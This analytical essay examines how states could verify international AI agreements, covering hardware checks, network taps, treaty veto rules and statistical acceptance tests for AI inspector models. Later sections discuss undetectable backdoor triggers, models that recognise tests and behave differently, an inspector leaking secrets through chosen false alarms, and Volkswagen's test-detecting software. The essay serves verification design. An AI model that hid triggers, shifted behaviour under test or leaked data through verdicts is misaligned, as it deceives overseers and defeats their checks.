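The other version, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), puts a checking device that both sides have vetted into a secure enclosure with the AI chip. The device can examine data going in and out, so neither side has to trust the AI chip. Some proposals would have the hardware block forbidden work, whereas Cankaya's system can only detect it afterwards. Blocking is an advantage if a single violation could do great harm. But the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip, and both sides must still trust the checking device.

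The criterion for the software in a trusted execution environment is easy to write, since the signed hash must match the golden copy. The chip is harder to test, and Gloria Z considers auditing the hardware the biggest problem facing the whole approach. Examining a modern chip destroys it, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the University of Oxford, adds that nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical. A state could take dozens apart and still not know whether the next one had been altered. One altered chip might be enough to expose a large amount of data from the machines around it.

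The host also has the chip in its own building, and the Oxford study notes that the version on NVIDIA's Hopper chips was not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Cankaya adds that rival governments are unlikely to trust a commercial supplier to resist its own government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates trusted execution environments for verifying AI workloads as still needing research and development.

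Cross-checking is the better basis for an agreement between the United States and China, since neither has to trust the other's chips. It is less suitable for countries without a chip industry. Cankaya treats a processor as untrusted unless the party made and assembled it at home, which most countries could not do. They would have to rely on an ally's device or the third party's. The Oxford study suggests running built-in checks and network taps in parallel, because an attacker would then have to defeat two systems that depend on different kinds of trust.

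### How ready the equipment is

According to the Oxford study, states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. The study estimates that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months, while new functions inside AI chips would take years to spread. It also says that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using network devices on a large scale.

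*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious about security, expecting that determined states could get around both built-in checks and external devices until research has advanced substantially. It names whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as interim options. These need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear.

These estimates are compatible because building a tap takes much less time than finding out whether a government can defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they call for specialists in computer and physical security to attack it afterwards.

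Several of the parts exist. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trades, and researchers at Rice University built a high-speed active warden in 2020 by reprogramming a network switch. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their own warden in software, at about 39 megabits a second. In their worst case, a 100,000-chip site could send out 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. The gap is less worrying because they wrote the simulation in Python, a slow language, and Google has processed 37 gigabits a second on a single ordinary server. But Cankaya reports that nobody has yet built an active warden directly into the circuits of a programmable chip, which a treaty would probably require.

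Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared different kinds of tap and run early experiments on wiping memory. It is also studying whether splitters will work on the much faster links between AI chips. Each splitter takes some of the light, and a fast link may not have enough to spare. The result will help determine whether monitors can record traffic inside a data centre or only at its edge.

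None of this tests the complete system. Cankaya's list of unsolved problems includes how to install the devices securely, how to power them, and how a device could raise an alarm that a hostile government could not suppress. Some of the criteria in the two tables could be agreed now, but no device is ready for testing.

One simpler measure, which would need less new equipment, is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a large model required much faster connections between chips than running one did. Scher and colleagues point out that slow cables would let a host run existing models but prevent it from training new ones. Inspectors can also check a cable far more easily than a processor. However, the measure depends on training continuing to need fast connections, and researchers are already developing ways to train with less communication between chips.

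### How a draft agreement would admit new tools

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Cankaya does. Their draft, published in November 2025, would stop the development of AI far more capable than people until it could be done safely. It would require groups of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in declared and monitored facilities.

Article VII gives an open-ended list of methods for checking how the chips are used, including inspectors, cameras, measurements of network traffic and reruns of declared work. The Coalition Technical Body, a staff organisation, would choose and update the methods, so it could adopt a network tap or an auditing environment without amending the agreement.

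Any member of the Executive Council, which would start with the United States and China, can veto the technical body's decisions. A new tool could therefore go into use if neither objected, which is quicker than requiring both to sign. But the draft sets no deadline for a veto and does not require a reason for one. It also contains no pass marks for equipment, so a state could block a tap that had passed every test in the tables above. The veto extends to any powers the Council delegates to the technical body.

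The draft's emergency procedure lets the head of the technical body change the limits on training, the size of the groups of chips that need monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research, but not the verification methods. These changes take effect immediately and last for 30 days.

If the technical body finds that existing methods cannot give enough assurance, the host must switch its chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Under Open Skies, a state lost very little by blocking a camera, but here a state that blocks a good tap may have to shut down its own data centres along with its rival's. That risk should discourage frivolous vetoes, although a state with fewer chips might decide that its rival would lose more from a shutdown.

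The shutdown rule depends on a finding by the technical body, and the draft doesn't exempt that finding from the veto. A host facing a shutdown could therefore block the finding and keep its chips running. The draft also doesn't define "sufficient assurance", so the two sides could argue about whether the rule applied.

The text would need two changes before a tool could be admitted because it had passed its tests. An annex would have to list the tests and pass marks, and a member would have to name the test a tool had failed in order to veto it. Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to future annexes, but the only annex they mention in Article VII would cover research into better methods.

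## Writing acceptance tests for AI models that act as inspectors

Acceptance tests are harder to write for an inspector model than for a tap, because some of the rules it would apply require judgement. A program can check whether a data centre is running an approved AI model by comparing hashes. But two competent people could read the same record and disagree about whether a new model deserves approval, or whether a customer who asked about a toxic compound was designing a pesticide or a weapon.

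*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains how the parties could confirm that models, data and code comply once they have a suite of evaluations, but it leaves writing those evaluations to others.

### Why proposals give the job to a model

The obvious alternative is a human inspector. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a monitor would find a person somewhat more trustworthy than an automated check. The host would find a person more worrying, because the parties can wipe a computer's memory after an audit but not a person's. People are also slow. If each record took ten minutes to read, 10,000 audits a day would occupy more than 200 full-time staff.

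Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe how a model could take the person's place. The parties agree on the model, its prompt (the written instructions it receives), and what may go in and come out. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. The model reads the company's code and databases in a sealed environment and can output only "YES" or "NO". It must also keep nothing from one audit to the next. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes much the same for data-centre traffic. An auditing computer could run any analysis on a sampled record, but could send out only a signed message that the record complied with the treaty and that a rerun had reproduced its hash.

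Google already uses a language model in a similar way, though for lower stakes, since an occasional misreading does little harm. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a model that runs in a trusted execution environment and reads private data from a voice-recording app to find out how people use the app.

In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would pioneer an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that such a system could help members interpret information, but could not create a verification regime that members have never agreed on. An inspector model likewise needs a rule that the parties have agreed on.

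Shumailov and colleagues concede that their approach offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, partly because nobody can mathematically define a correct answer to a question in ordinary language. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a question that does have an exact answer. They gave it a thousand random networks of points and asked whether a proposed colouring avoided giving linked points the same colour. The model was right 35 per cent of the time and recognised 14 per cent of the valid colourings. Current models are far more capable, but a few lines of ordinary code would do this perfectly, and even Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at writing such code than at judging the colourings. The parties would be wise to use ordinary programs wherever a rule has an exact answer and keep the inspector model for the rest.

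### What the parties can check exactly

An acceptance test for an inspector model would combine exact checks with samples. The pass marks in the last two rows are illustrations.

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The approved model is running | Hash its weights and compare them with the golden copy | Every bit matches |
| It has the agreed instructions | Hash the prompt | Every bit matches |
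| Only a verdict leaves | Check every output | One of the permitted words, after a fixed time |
| Nothing carries over between audits | Audit one record before and after many others | The two results are identical |
| It catches violations | Give it planted violations | No miss in 299 cases of each kind |
| It passes honest work | Give it records that both sides accept as compliant | No alarm in 3,000 records |

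A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype that hashes the weights when it starts. After each run, the hardware signs another hash that links the model, prompt, input and output. Anyone with the right reference values can then confirm which model produced an answer and from which prompt and input, but the signature does not show that the answer was correct.

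The fixed time in the third row also comes from their design. Language models produce text one token at a time, so longer answers take longer, and an observer who times an answer could learn something about the private data. To prevent this, the prototype always generates the same number of tokens and discards the padding.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this kind of security as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. Cankaya's auditing environment would rely less on any one chip, because each party could hash the weights on its own cluster.

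### Counting planted violations

The last two rows of the table cover the quality of the model's judgement, which the parties can only estimate from a sample of test cases. To be 95 per cent confident that the model misses fewer than 1 per cent of violations, they could plant 299 violations and require it to catch them all. A model that misses 1 per cent would pass that test with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 0.05. If they want to allow one miss, they must plant about 473.

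Both tests would reject many good inspectors. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, would pass the first test only 22 per cent of the time and the second 32 per cent. If the parties allowed up to five misses in about 1,050 cases, the same model would pass 57 per cent of the time, with the same protection for the monitor. Planted cases cost far less than plutonium measurements, so the parties have little reason to choose the smallest test.

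The main danger is a kind of violation that the inspector always misses, because a host that discovers it can repeat it indefinitely. Random misses are less dangerous. If an inspector missed half of all violations at random, a host with ten violations in the audited sample would escape detection only about once in a thousand times.

An overall miss rate can hide such a gap. Suppose 299 planted cases cover ten kinds of violation, with about 30 of each. Even if the inspector catches them all, its miss rate for any one kind could be as high as 9.5 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent for every kind, the parties would need 299 cases of each, or 2,990 in total. The cases must also differ from one another. Three hundred rewordings of the same 20 ideas may be little better than 20 cases, and an inspector that catches all 20 could still have a miss rate as high as 14 per cent.

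False alarms need a much stricter limit, because nearly all the records will contain no violation. With 10,000 audits a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means ten false alarms daily. If one record in 100,000 contained a violation, the sample would include one about every ten days, by which time the inspector would have raised 100 false alarms. Staff who had found nothing in the first 90 might investigate the next alarm less carefully.

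To bring false alarms down to one a week at 10,000 records a day, the parties would need a rate of one in 70,000. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 210,000 honest records without a single alarm, which the computers could process in three weeks. Getting both governments to accept that all 210,000 records were honest would be much harder.

### Who writes the cases

Every planted case needs an agreed right answer. Before testing a model, the parties could have their own experts label the same records separately and see how often they agree. If the experts disagree about 5 per cent of the records, requiring a model to have an error rate below 1 per cent means very little. It would be better to clarify the rule and label the records again than to drop the disputed ones. Dropping them would make the test easier than the real job, since a cheater would probably work in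 the areas where experts disagree.

The monitor also fears missed violations, while the host fears false alarms. It therefore makes sense for the monitor to write the violations and the host to write the honest records, with each side entitled to challenge the other's labels. If the roles were reversed, the host might write violations so obvious that a lenient inspector would pass, and the monitor might write honest records so easy that an inspector prone to false alarms would pass.

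There are good reasons to keep the cases secret until the test. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, warns that a party that knows the questions can "teach to the test" and satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Some cases are also dangerous to reveal, because a test of whether an inspector recognises work on biological weapons may have to include information about them. But a host has reason to distrust a test it has never seen, since the monitor could use secret cases to impose a stricter rule than the parties agreed to.

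The parties can reduce this conflict by running the test in a set order. First, the supplier commits to a final version of the model by giving both sides a hash of its weights. The parties then draw cases at random from their secret pools and run the test. Afterwards they reveal those cases, so that either side can dispute an answer, and never use them again. This adapts the late choice that protects monitors in warhead inspections, because the supplier must finish its work before anyone knows which cases will be drawn.

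### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A supplier may also want to keep the model's weights secret, and then neither side can simply give its material to the other. Several organisations have tested a way to deal with this.

The first trial, in 2024, involved OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, the AI company Anthropic and staff from Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each side loaded its material onto its own server, along with a mock version in the same format but with invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code. Both organisations then reviewed the code and signed their approval without seeing each other's data. The real material went by encrypted channels to an NVIDIA H100 chip in a trusted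 execution environment, which ran the code, released the result to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the material, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest was mostly people reaching agreement. Nobody could spend that long on each of 10,000 audits a day, so the parties would have to approve an inspector's code once and then run it many times.

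The organisations in this trial used stand-ins for their secrets, although Harack describes it as a demonstration on private data. Anthropic's stand-in was GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and the institute's was five rows from a public collection of biology questions. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

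A second trial, announced on 27 August 2026, came closer. Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its commercial models, with questions that Google could not see (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately ran its own private questions. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

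*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports several gaps in its method. The plan was for each side to hide sensitive parts of its code, while the system guaranteed that the hidden parts called only harmless, publicly known functions. Gemini depended on too much of Google's own software for that, so AVERI had to accept code that it could not fully inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get an identical copy to compare, and Google's own service checked the signed report of what was running. The chips were also in Google's cloud. The method's security depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against a user, and here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. AVERI could reasonably accept this from a partner, but a state probably could not accept it from a rival.

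The trials did not measure how well a model judges compliance, but they are still useful evidence about acceptance tests, because an inspector's supplier and the people who write its test cases would be in the same position as Google and AVERI.

Secrecy is worth this trouble because test questions quickly lose their value once exposed. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. They also mention a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best result. Repeated attempts would undermine an acceptance test too. An inspector with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of catching all 299 violations. If a supplier could submit 27 such inspectors, each tested on fresh cases, there would be about a 75 per cent chance that at least one would pass.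 The parties should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a longer test after each failure.

### Violations that nobody thought to plant

Planted cases show how an inspector handles the violations that the test designers imagined. A cheating host would look for violations the designers missed. It would also have an advantage that a warhead's owner lacks, because it produces the records that the inspector reads.

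Shumailov and colleagues point out that if a model's weights are public, an adversary can experiment on its own copy until it finds inputs that mislead the model. This is a reason for the monitor to keep its inspector's weights secret. The host can tolerate secret weights more easily than a secret circuit in a warhead detector, provided that the auditing environment lets nothing out except a permitted word. Even when the weights are secret, the hash shows that the inspector in use is the one that passed the test.

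The testers can also let a red team attack the inspector directly. Duddu and He did something similar to test defences meant to stop a model from revealing private details in its answers. They assumed the attacker knew the defences, and their automated attacks searched for questions that would extract details the attacker already knew. A defence that survives such an attack should also withstand an attacker who knows less, but a state could spend far more on the search than any red team.

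Duddu and He's results also depend on the judge. They report negligible leakage, including through paraphrase, but they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to filter the answers and to judge whether the filtered answers still revealed anything indirectly. A paraphrase that got past the filter could easily get past the judge for the same reason. In an acceptance test, the right answers should come from people or from the way the case was built, not from a model related to the one under test.

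### Concealed triggers

A model can also contain a trigger, a hidden condition that makes it behave differently, like a hidden switch in a detector. An inspector model with a trigger might pass any record that contains a certain pattern and judge all others correctly.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can build in a hidden trigger that nobody can detect in any practical amount of time by giving the model inputs and reading its outputs. Planted cases therefore cannot be relied on to find such a trigger, and running 300,000 of them would help no more than running 300. The trigger can work like a digital signature, which is easy to produce with the secret key and practically impossible to produce without it.

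Examining the weights can help, but not always. According to *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier shown that in some restricted types of model, a trigger can stay hidden even from an examiner who sees everything. They left open whether this holds for models in general. The 2024 paper extends the result to neural networks and language models whose developers scramble them after training to hide how they work. The parties could refuse scrambled models, but ordinary weights are already hard to interpret.

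The outlook is more encouraging for triggers that an attacker plants by slipping examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot hide such a trigger too well for a defender to learn, because the model must also learn it from examples. A defender with the same number of examples, labelled to show which ones set off the trigger, can learn it by running the same training process.

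Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker and the defender succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the secret was the kind of problem used in cryptography, both did no better than chance.

The proof does not cover attackers who write a trigger directly into the weights or manipulate the random numbers used in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues do. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger working, which a monitor testing a new inspector would not have. A red team or a defector might provide examples later. The monitor could then search old audits for the trigger, because the host must keep its records.

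These results matter for deciding who supplies the inspector. The host writes the records, so the most dangerous trigger is one the host knows. If the host supplied the only inspector, it could use the methods that Kaneko's result does not cover, and the monitor could not reliably find the trigger. If the monitor trains its own inspector and guards the weights, the host's best chance may be to plant examples in public text that the monitor's developers collect. A trigger planted this way can at least be learned from examples.

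### Models that recognise a test

An AI inspector could behave differently under test even if nobody had planted anything in it. Recent models can often detect that they are being evaluated, and the written reasoning of some includes comments that a task looks like a test.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which makes test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use. The Mayak rule that no processor could detect which mode the machine was in has no equivalent for a language model, which may infer from a record's content whether the record is real.

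Invented customer records are good enough for testing whether an auditing environment computes hashes correctly, since a hashing program processes real and invented data the same way. They are less reliable for testing a model's judgement if the model can distinguish them from real ones.

Testers can make a test more like ordinary work by hiding one violation among every 1,000 honest records, instead of making half the records violations. At that ratio, a test with 299 violations would need about 299,000 records, or 30 days of testing at 10,000 a day. It would also include more than enough honest records to show a false-alarm rate of one a week. It would not prove that the model had failed to recognise the test, and the parties have no agreed way of measuring how much recognition is acceptable.

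### Using more than one inspector

The usual solution proposed for these problems is for each side to run its own model. To fool the inspection, a trigger known to the host would then have to be in the monitor's model as well. But the parties must decide how to combine the models' verdicts.

Suppose two AI inspectors each miss 1 per cent of violations and raise false alarms on 0.1 per cent of honest records, and that their mistakes are independent. If an alarm from either one counts, they will raise about 20 false alarms a day in 10,000 daily audits. If both must raise the alarm, false alarms fall to about one every 100 days, but a host could in effect veto every finding by supplying an inspector that never objects.

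A third inspector, from a party that both sides accept, makes a majority vote possible. Three honest inspectors would raise a false alarm about once a month and miss about 0.03 per cent of violations. Even if the host's inspector approved everything, the other two would together miss only about 2 per cent. Two rivals may have trouble finding a third party with a capable model of its own.

The assumption of independence is weak because developers train many models on similar text with similar methods, so the models may make the same mistakes. If only a tenth of an inspector's false alarms were common to all three, a majority vote would raise about one false alarm a day instead of one a month. Shared misses would be worse, because a host could exploit them. The parties can measure the overlap by giving all the inspectors the same cases and counting how often they make the same errors. Duddu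 and He chose their filter from a different developer and model family than the models it supervised, a sensible precaution that does not guarantee independence.

Separate inspectors also conflict with the rule that nothing leaves the auditing environment unless the clusters' findings match. Two honest inspectors would disagree in about 20 of every 10,000 audits, far above the illustrative limit of one. One solution is to run all the inspectors on every cluster. The clusters' records of each inspector's conclusion should then match exactly, and a separate, simple program could count the votes.

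### How much a verdict can reveal

Short outputs protect the host, but even a yes or no can carry a message if the monitor's inspector is dishonest. Suppose the parties tolerate ten false alarms a day in 10,000 audits and let the monitor see which records caused them. The inspector could send about 111 bits a day by choosing which ten records to flag, since there are roughly 2¹¹¹ ways to choose ten records from 10,000. It could send a 128-bit encryption key in two days without exceeding the limit.

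The parties could instead release one verdict for the whole day, which reduces the leak to one bit. With ten false alarms expected each day, almost every day would include at least one, so the verdict would need a threshold. If it turned red only after more than 20 alarms, an honest host would get a red verdict about once in 20 months. A host would get one on most days if 0.2 per cent of its records were violations, but rarely if 0.01 per cent were. A daily verdict therefore suits rules about large-scale activity, but is a poor way to enforce a rule that a host could seriously break with a single record.

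### When people have to decide

Some disagreements will still need human judgement. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests bringing in human assessors when an automated check finds a problem or the monitor challenges a particular record. They would work in a neutral data centre that both sides monitor, and see only material that the host had agreed to show them. They would send out one bit for each decision, possibly using a flag visible from outside the building. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine secret source code in tightly controlled rooms, which provides some precedent for letting outsiders see such material.

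The difficulty is that assessors would know the host's secrets afterwards. A moderate rule might ban them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, they might have to live and work in isolation for years, which the Oxford study describes as unworkable in most situations but possible as a last resort to save an important agreement. The number of referrals therefore matters a great deal, because twenty disputed records a day would expose assessors to thousands of the host's secrets a year, while one a month would expose them to a dozen.

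War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a jointly run technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with other evidence and ask for managed access, a restricted form of inspection, if something looked wrong. The parties would define in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Anyone writing test cases for an inspector model needs the same definition first, to know which records the model should flag.

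## Keeping approval valid through updates, faults and predictable tests

An acceptance test measures one version of a tool on the days of the test. Later the parties will have to replace that version, explain its errors, and find out whether it works equally well when nobody is testing it. Governments have already faced similar problems with encryption software and diesel cars.

### When a security fix has no approval

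The United States and Canada jointly approve cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data. An accredited independent laboratory tests each module against a standard called FIPS 140, and officials from the two countries review its report. According to *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, from the American standards institute NIST, U.S. agencies must treat data encrypted with an unapproved module as unencrypted. Approval lasts five years, or two if the reviewers relied more heavily on the laboratory's work.

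The certificate covers one version of a module in the environment where the laboratory tested it. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that if the maker corrects a flaw, the corrected version is unapproved even though the old one keeps its approval. An agency may then have to choose between an approved module that attackers know how to exploit and a safer one without approval. NIST strongly recommends installing the correction first and then quickly seeking approval for it.

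The amount of retesting depends on the change. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) lists twelve kinds of submission, of which these four matter most here:

| Change | What the laboratory does | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on security | Confirms this and repeats any affected tests | Same certificate and expiry date |
| Fix for a publicly listed vulnerability | Confirms that the maker changed nothing else, then runs the affected tests and a short standard set | Same certificate and expiry date, usually without the vulnerable version |
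| Less than 30 per cent of the security features | Runs the affected tests and the full standard set | New certificate for five years |
| Anything larger | Tests the module as if it were new | New certificate for five years |

The 30 per cent limit applies separately to each category of feature, such as algorithms or self-tests. A maker that changed two of a module's ten approved security services would count that as 20 per cent. The route for urgent fixes is quick because the maker cannot add other improvements and does not have to meet most of the guidance issued since the original approval.

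If somebody reports a flaw in an approved module, the two governments and the laboratory investigate. They can revoke the approval, add a warning to the public list, or do nothing. Agencies must stop using a revoked module, but they may keep a module in existing systems after its approval expires.

These rules are sensible, but long waits for review undermine them. An Amazon security module had spent at least 377 days in the approval process by June 2026, 329 of them waiting for a review to start, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. An Intel module took at least 341 days, including 250 in the same queue, according to sec-certs. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and with faster software releases. They are developing ways for laboratories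 to submit test evidence that computers can process.

FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for government use, could not wait for the approval queue to shorten. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) points out that some of the most notorious security flaws, including Heartbleed, were in cryptographic software. FedRAMP (2025) adopted a policy of generally preferring a corrected module without approval to an approved module with a known flaw. Companies that install unapproved updates must keep proof that each major new version was submitted for approval within six months of its release. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), a module's approval does not cover new algorithms added to it.

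### Replacing an inspector model

An agreement on AI could copy most of this, but not the 30 per cent rule. A laboratory can count the separate functions of a cryptographic module, but nobody can predict which of an inspector model's verdicts will change when a developer adjusts a few of its billions of weights. Any change to the weights or the prompt should therefore require the full acceptance test, with planted violations that the supplier has not seen.

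A change to the surrounding software needs less checking. The parties can repeat old audits and require the same verdicts. If 3,000 repeated audits all give the same verdicts as before, the parties can be 95 per cent confident that the change affects fewer than 0.1 per cent of verdicts on records of that kind. Nearly all old records will show no violation, so the parties should also repeat some audits of planted violations to check that they are still detected.

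The full test described earlier, with 299 violations hidden among 299,000 honest records, would take about 30 days if nobody had to wait for a reviewer, compared with the year that the Amazon and Intel modules spent in the process. A deadline for the review therefore matters as much as the content of the test.

Even 30 days is a long time if the monitor has just learned that a certain phrase makes its inspector approve anything. The parties could agree beforehand on a provisional approval:

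- The corrected model starts work at once, alongside the approved one.
- If only the corrected model raises an alarm, the parties investigate the record but do not treat the alarm as a finding against the host.
- The provisional approval ends after 60 days unless the corrected model has passed the full test.

The host would risk little, because the auditing environment releases only the agreed verdict, whichever model is running. The main drawback for the host would be extra false alarms, which the parties could cap. The same clause would be more dangerous for a network tap, since a bad update might leak data. Cankaya's taps have circuits that nobody can reprogram, so correcting one would require installing and testing new hardware.

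The agreement also has to cover periods when an approval has expired and no replacement is ready. If audits stopped then, a host could benefit from delaying the replacement. It would be better to keep using the old inspector until a new one passes, much as agencies may keep expired modules in existing systems. If the old inspector has a flaw too serious for that, the taps can keep recording, and the new inspector can check the recordings once it passes.

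### Telling a fault from a violation

An approved tool can also fail without anybody changing it. Cankaya gives three possible causes for a mismatch between a rerun of a host's work and the recorded output, and the mismatch looks the same in each case: the host cheated, a cosmic ray changed a bit in a computer's memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case.

A cheater will use "malfunction" as an excuse if the monitor accepts it, but treating every software error as a violation will lead to false accusations that soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya therefore proposes testing the system before use to learn which faults are normal and where they come from. The parties would then agree on a rate of faults they will tolerate, and on a procedure in which the host discloses more at each stage of an investigation. The procedure must end with a finding of either technical error or malice.

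Cankaya's draft gives no figure for the tolerated rate, so the numbers and stages here are invented. Suppose the auditors check 10,000 records a day and the parties tolerate one mismatch in 10,000, which allows an average of seven mismatches a week. Random variation will sometimes produce more, so the parties agree to investigate only if there are at least 15 in a week. If faults occur independently, an honest host at exactly the tolerated rate would reach 15 about once in 175 weeks.

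One week there are 19:

| Stage | What the host discloses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the 19 audits on every cluster | Nothing new | Seven now match, so the fault was in the auditing environment |
| Compare the other 12 with maintenance logs | Software versions and repair dates | Nine come from one new software version |
| Audit 300 more records from each of the three machines behind the rest | More records, inside the sealed room | Two machines have faulty memory, while the third has repeated mismatches with no known cause |
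| Let agreed human assessors study the third machine's records | The records themselves, to a few people | The host explains the mismatches or faces the agreed penalty |

Repeating an audit removes random errors made during the audit itself, but not errors in the original work, because the host's record contains the wrong output. The nine mismatches at the second stage need particular care, since a host could blame any mismatch on faulty software. The auditors can check this claim by rerunning the work with the same faulty version. If the software was the cause, the rerun should reproduce the wrong output exactly.

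Cankaya's requirement that every investigation end in a finding of error or malice may be too demanding, because deliberate tampering that imitates a damaged memory chip could leave the same evidence as a real fault. The parties can still agree on what happens if the cause remains unknown. For example, the machine could stay disconnected until it passes 3,000 audits, and a third unexplained case within a year could count as a breach.

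### How a generous fault rate helps a cheater

Suppose the equipment is better than the parties assumed, and honest mismatches occur only once in 100,000 audits. The host would then have 0.7 honest mismatches a week and an allowance of seven. It could falsify 0.009 per cent of its records, adding 6.3 mismatches a week, and look the same as an honest host at the tolerated rate. If records are proportional to computing, that share corresponds to 18 chips in a data centre of 200,000.

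If the parties had instead tolerated one mismatch in 1,000, the host could hide the work of about 198 chips. Based on Scher and colleagues' estimate for H100 chips, 198 chips could complete a banned training run in about two months, while 18 would need nearly two years.

The parties can reduce this cover by measuring the real fault rate before they set the tolerated rate. If 300,000 audits of work known to be honest produced no mismatch, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At 10,000 audits a day, that would take a month. They should also repeat every failed audit, even in a week with only two failures, and use the allowance only to decide when the host must disclose more.

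The limit also protects the host against a dishonest cluster that leaks bits by disagreeing on purpose. Counting each cluster's disagreements separately would expose one that repeatedly disagreed with the other two.

### Diesel cars that passed the laboratory test

Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected when a vehicle was being tested and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the models with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

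Regulators had published a fixed test procedure, which made the test easy for Volkswagen's software to detect. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice, which described these inputs as closely matching the conditions of the official test.

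The study that exposed the gap began because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, as Thiruvengadam (2019) recalls. The researchers were not looking for fraud. The ICCT gave engineers at West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

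In spring 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, along highways and up a mountain. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reports that one car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The third generally met the limit except on hills. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the first two cars as Volkswagens.

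Both Volkswagens also went through the official test cycle in a California government laboratory, where one emitted about half the permitted amount and the other less than 40 per cent. Repeating that test thousands of times would have increased confidence in a result that did not apply to the road.

A single road test could have been misleading too. The second Volkswagen was also driven nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. But it met the limit on flat stretches with cruise control holding a steady highway speed, so an examiner who tested it only under those conditions would have passed it.

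Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their measurements could not show why emissions were so high. Almost 16 months passed between their report in May 2014 and Volkswagen's admission in September 2015. On 25 September the EPA announced that it would start screening for such software. California's regulator, CARB (2015), told Volkswagen in a letter of 2 November that it had used new tests outside the standard cycles on an Audi and a Volkswagen with 3-litre engines. The same day, the EPA accused the company of cheating with those engines too. Volkswagen then admitted that the software had been in all its American 3-litre diesels since 2009. The new tests detected the cheating in less than six weeks, after the standard test had missed it for six years, although by then regulators knew which manufacturer to suspect.

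### Testing on the road

European officials already knew that cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. According to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), they had set up a working group in January 2011 to develop a road test. At first the test was used only to collect data. Since 1 September 2017, new models have had to pass it.

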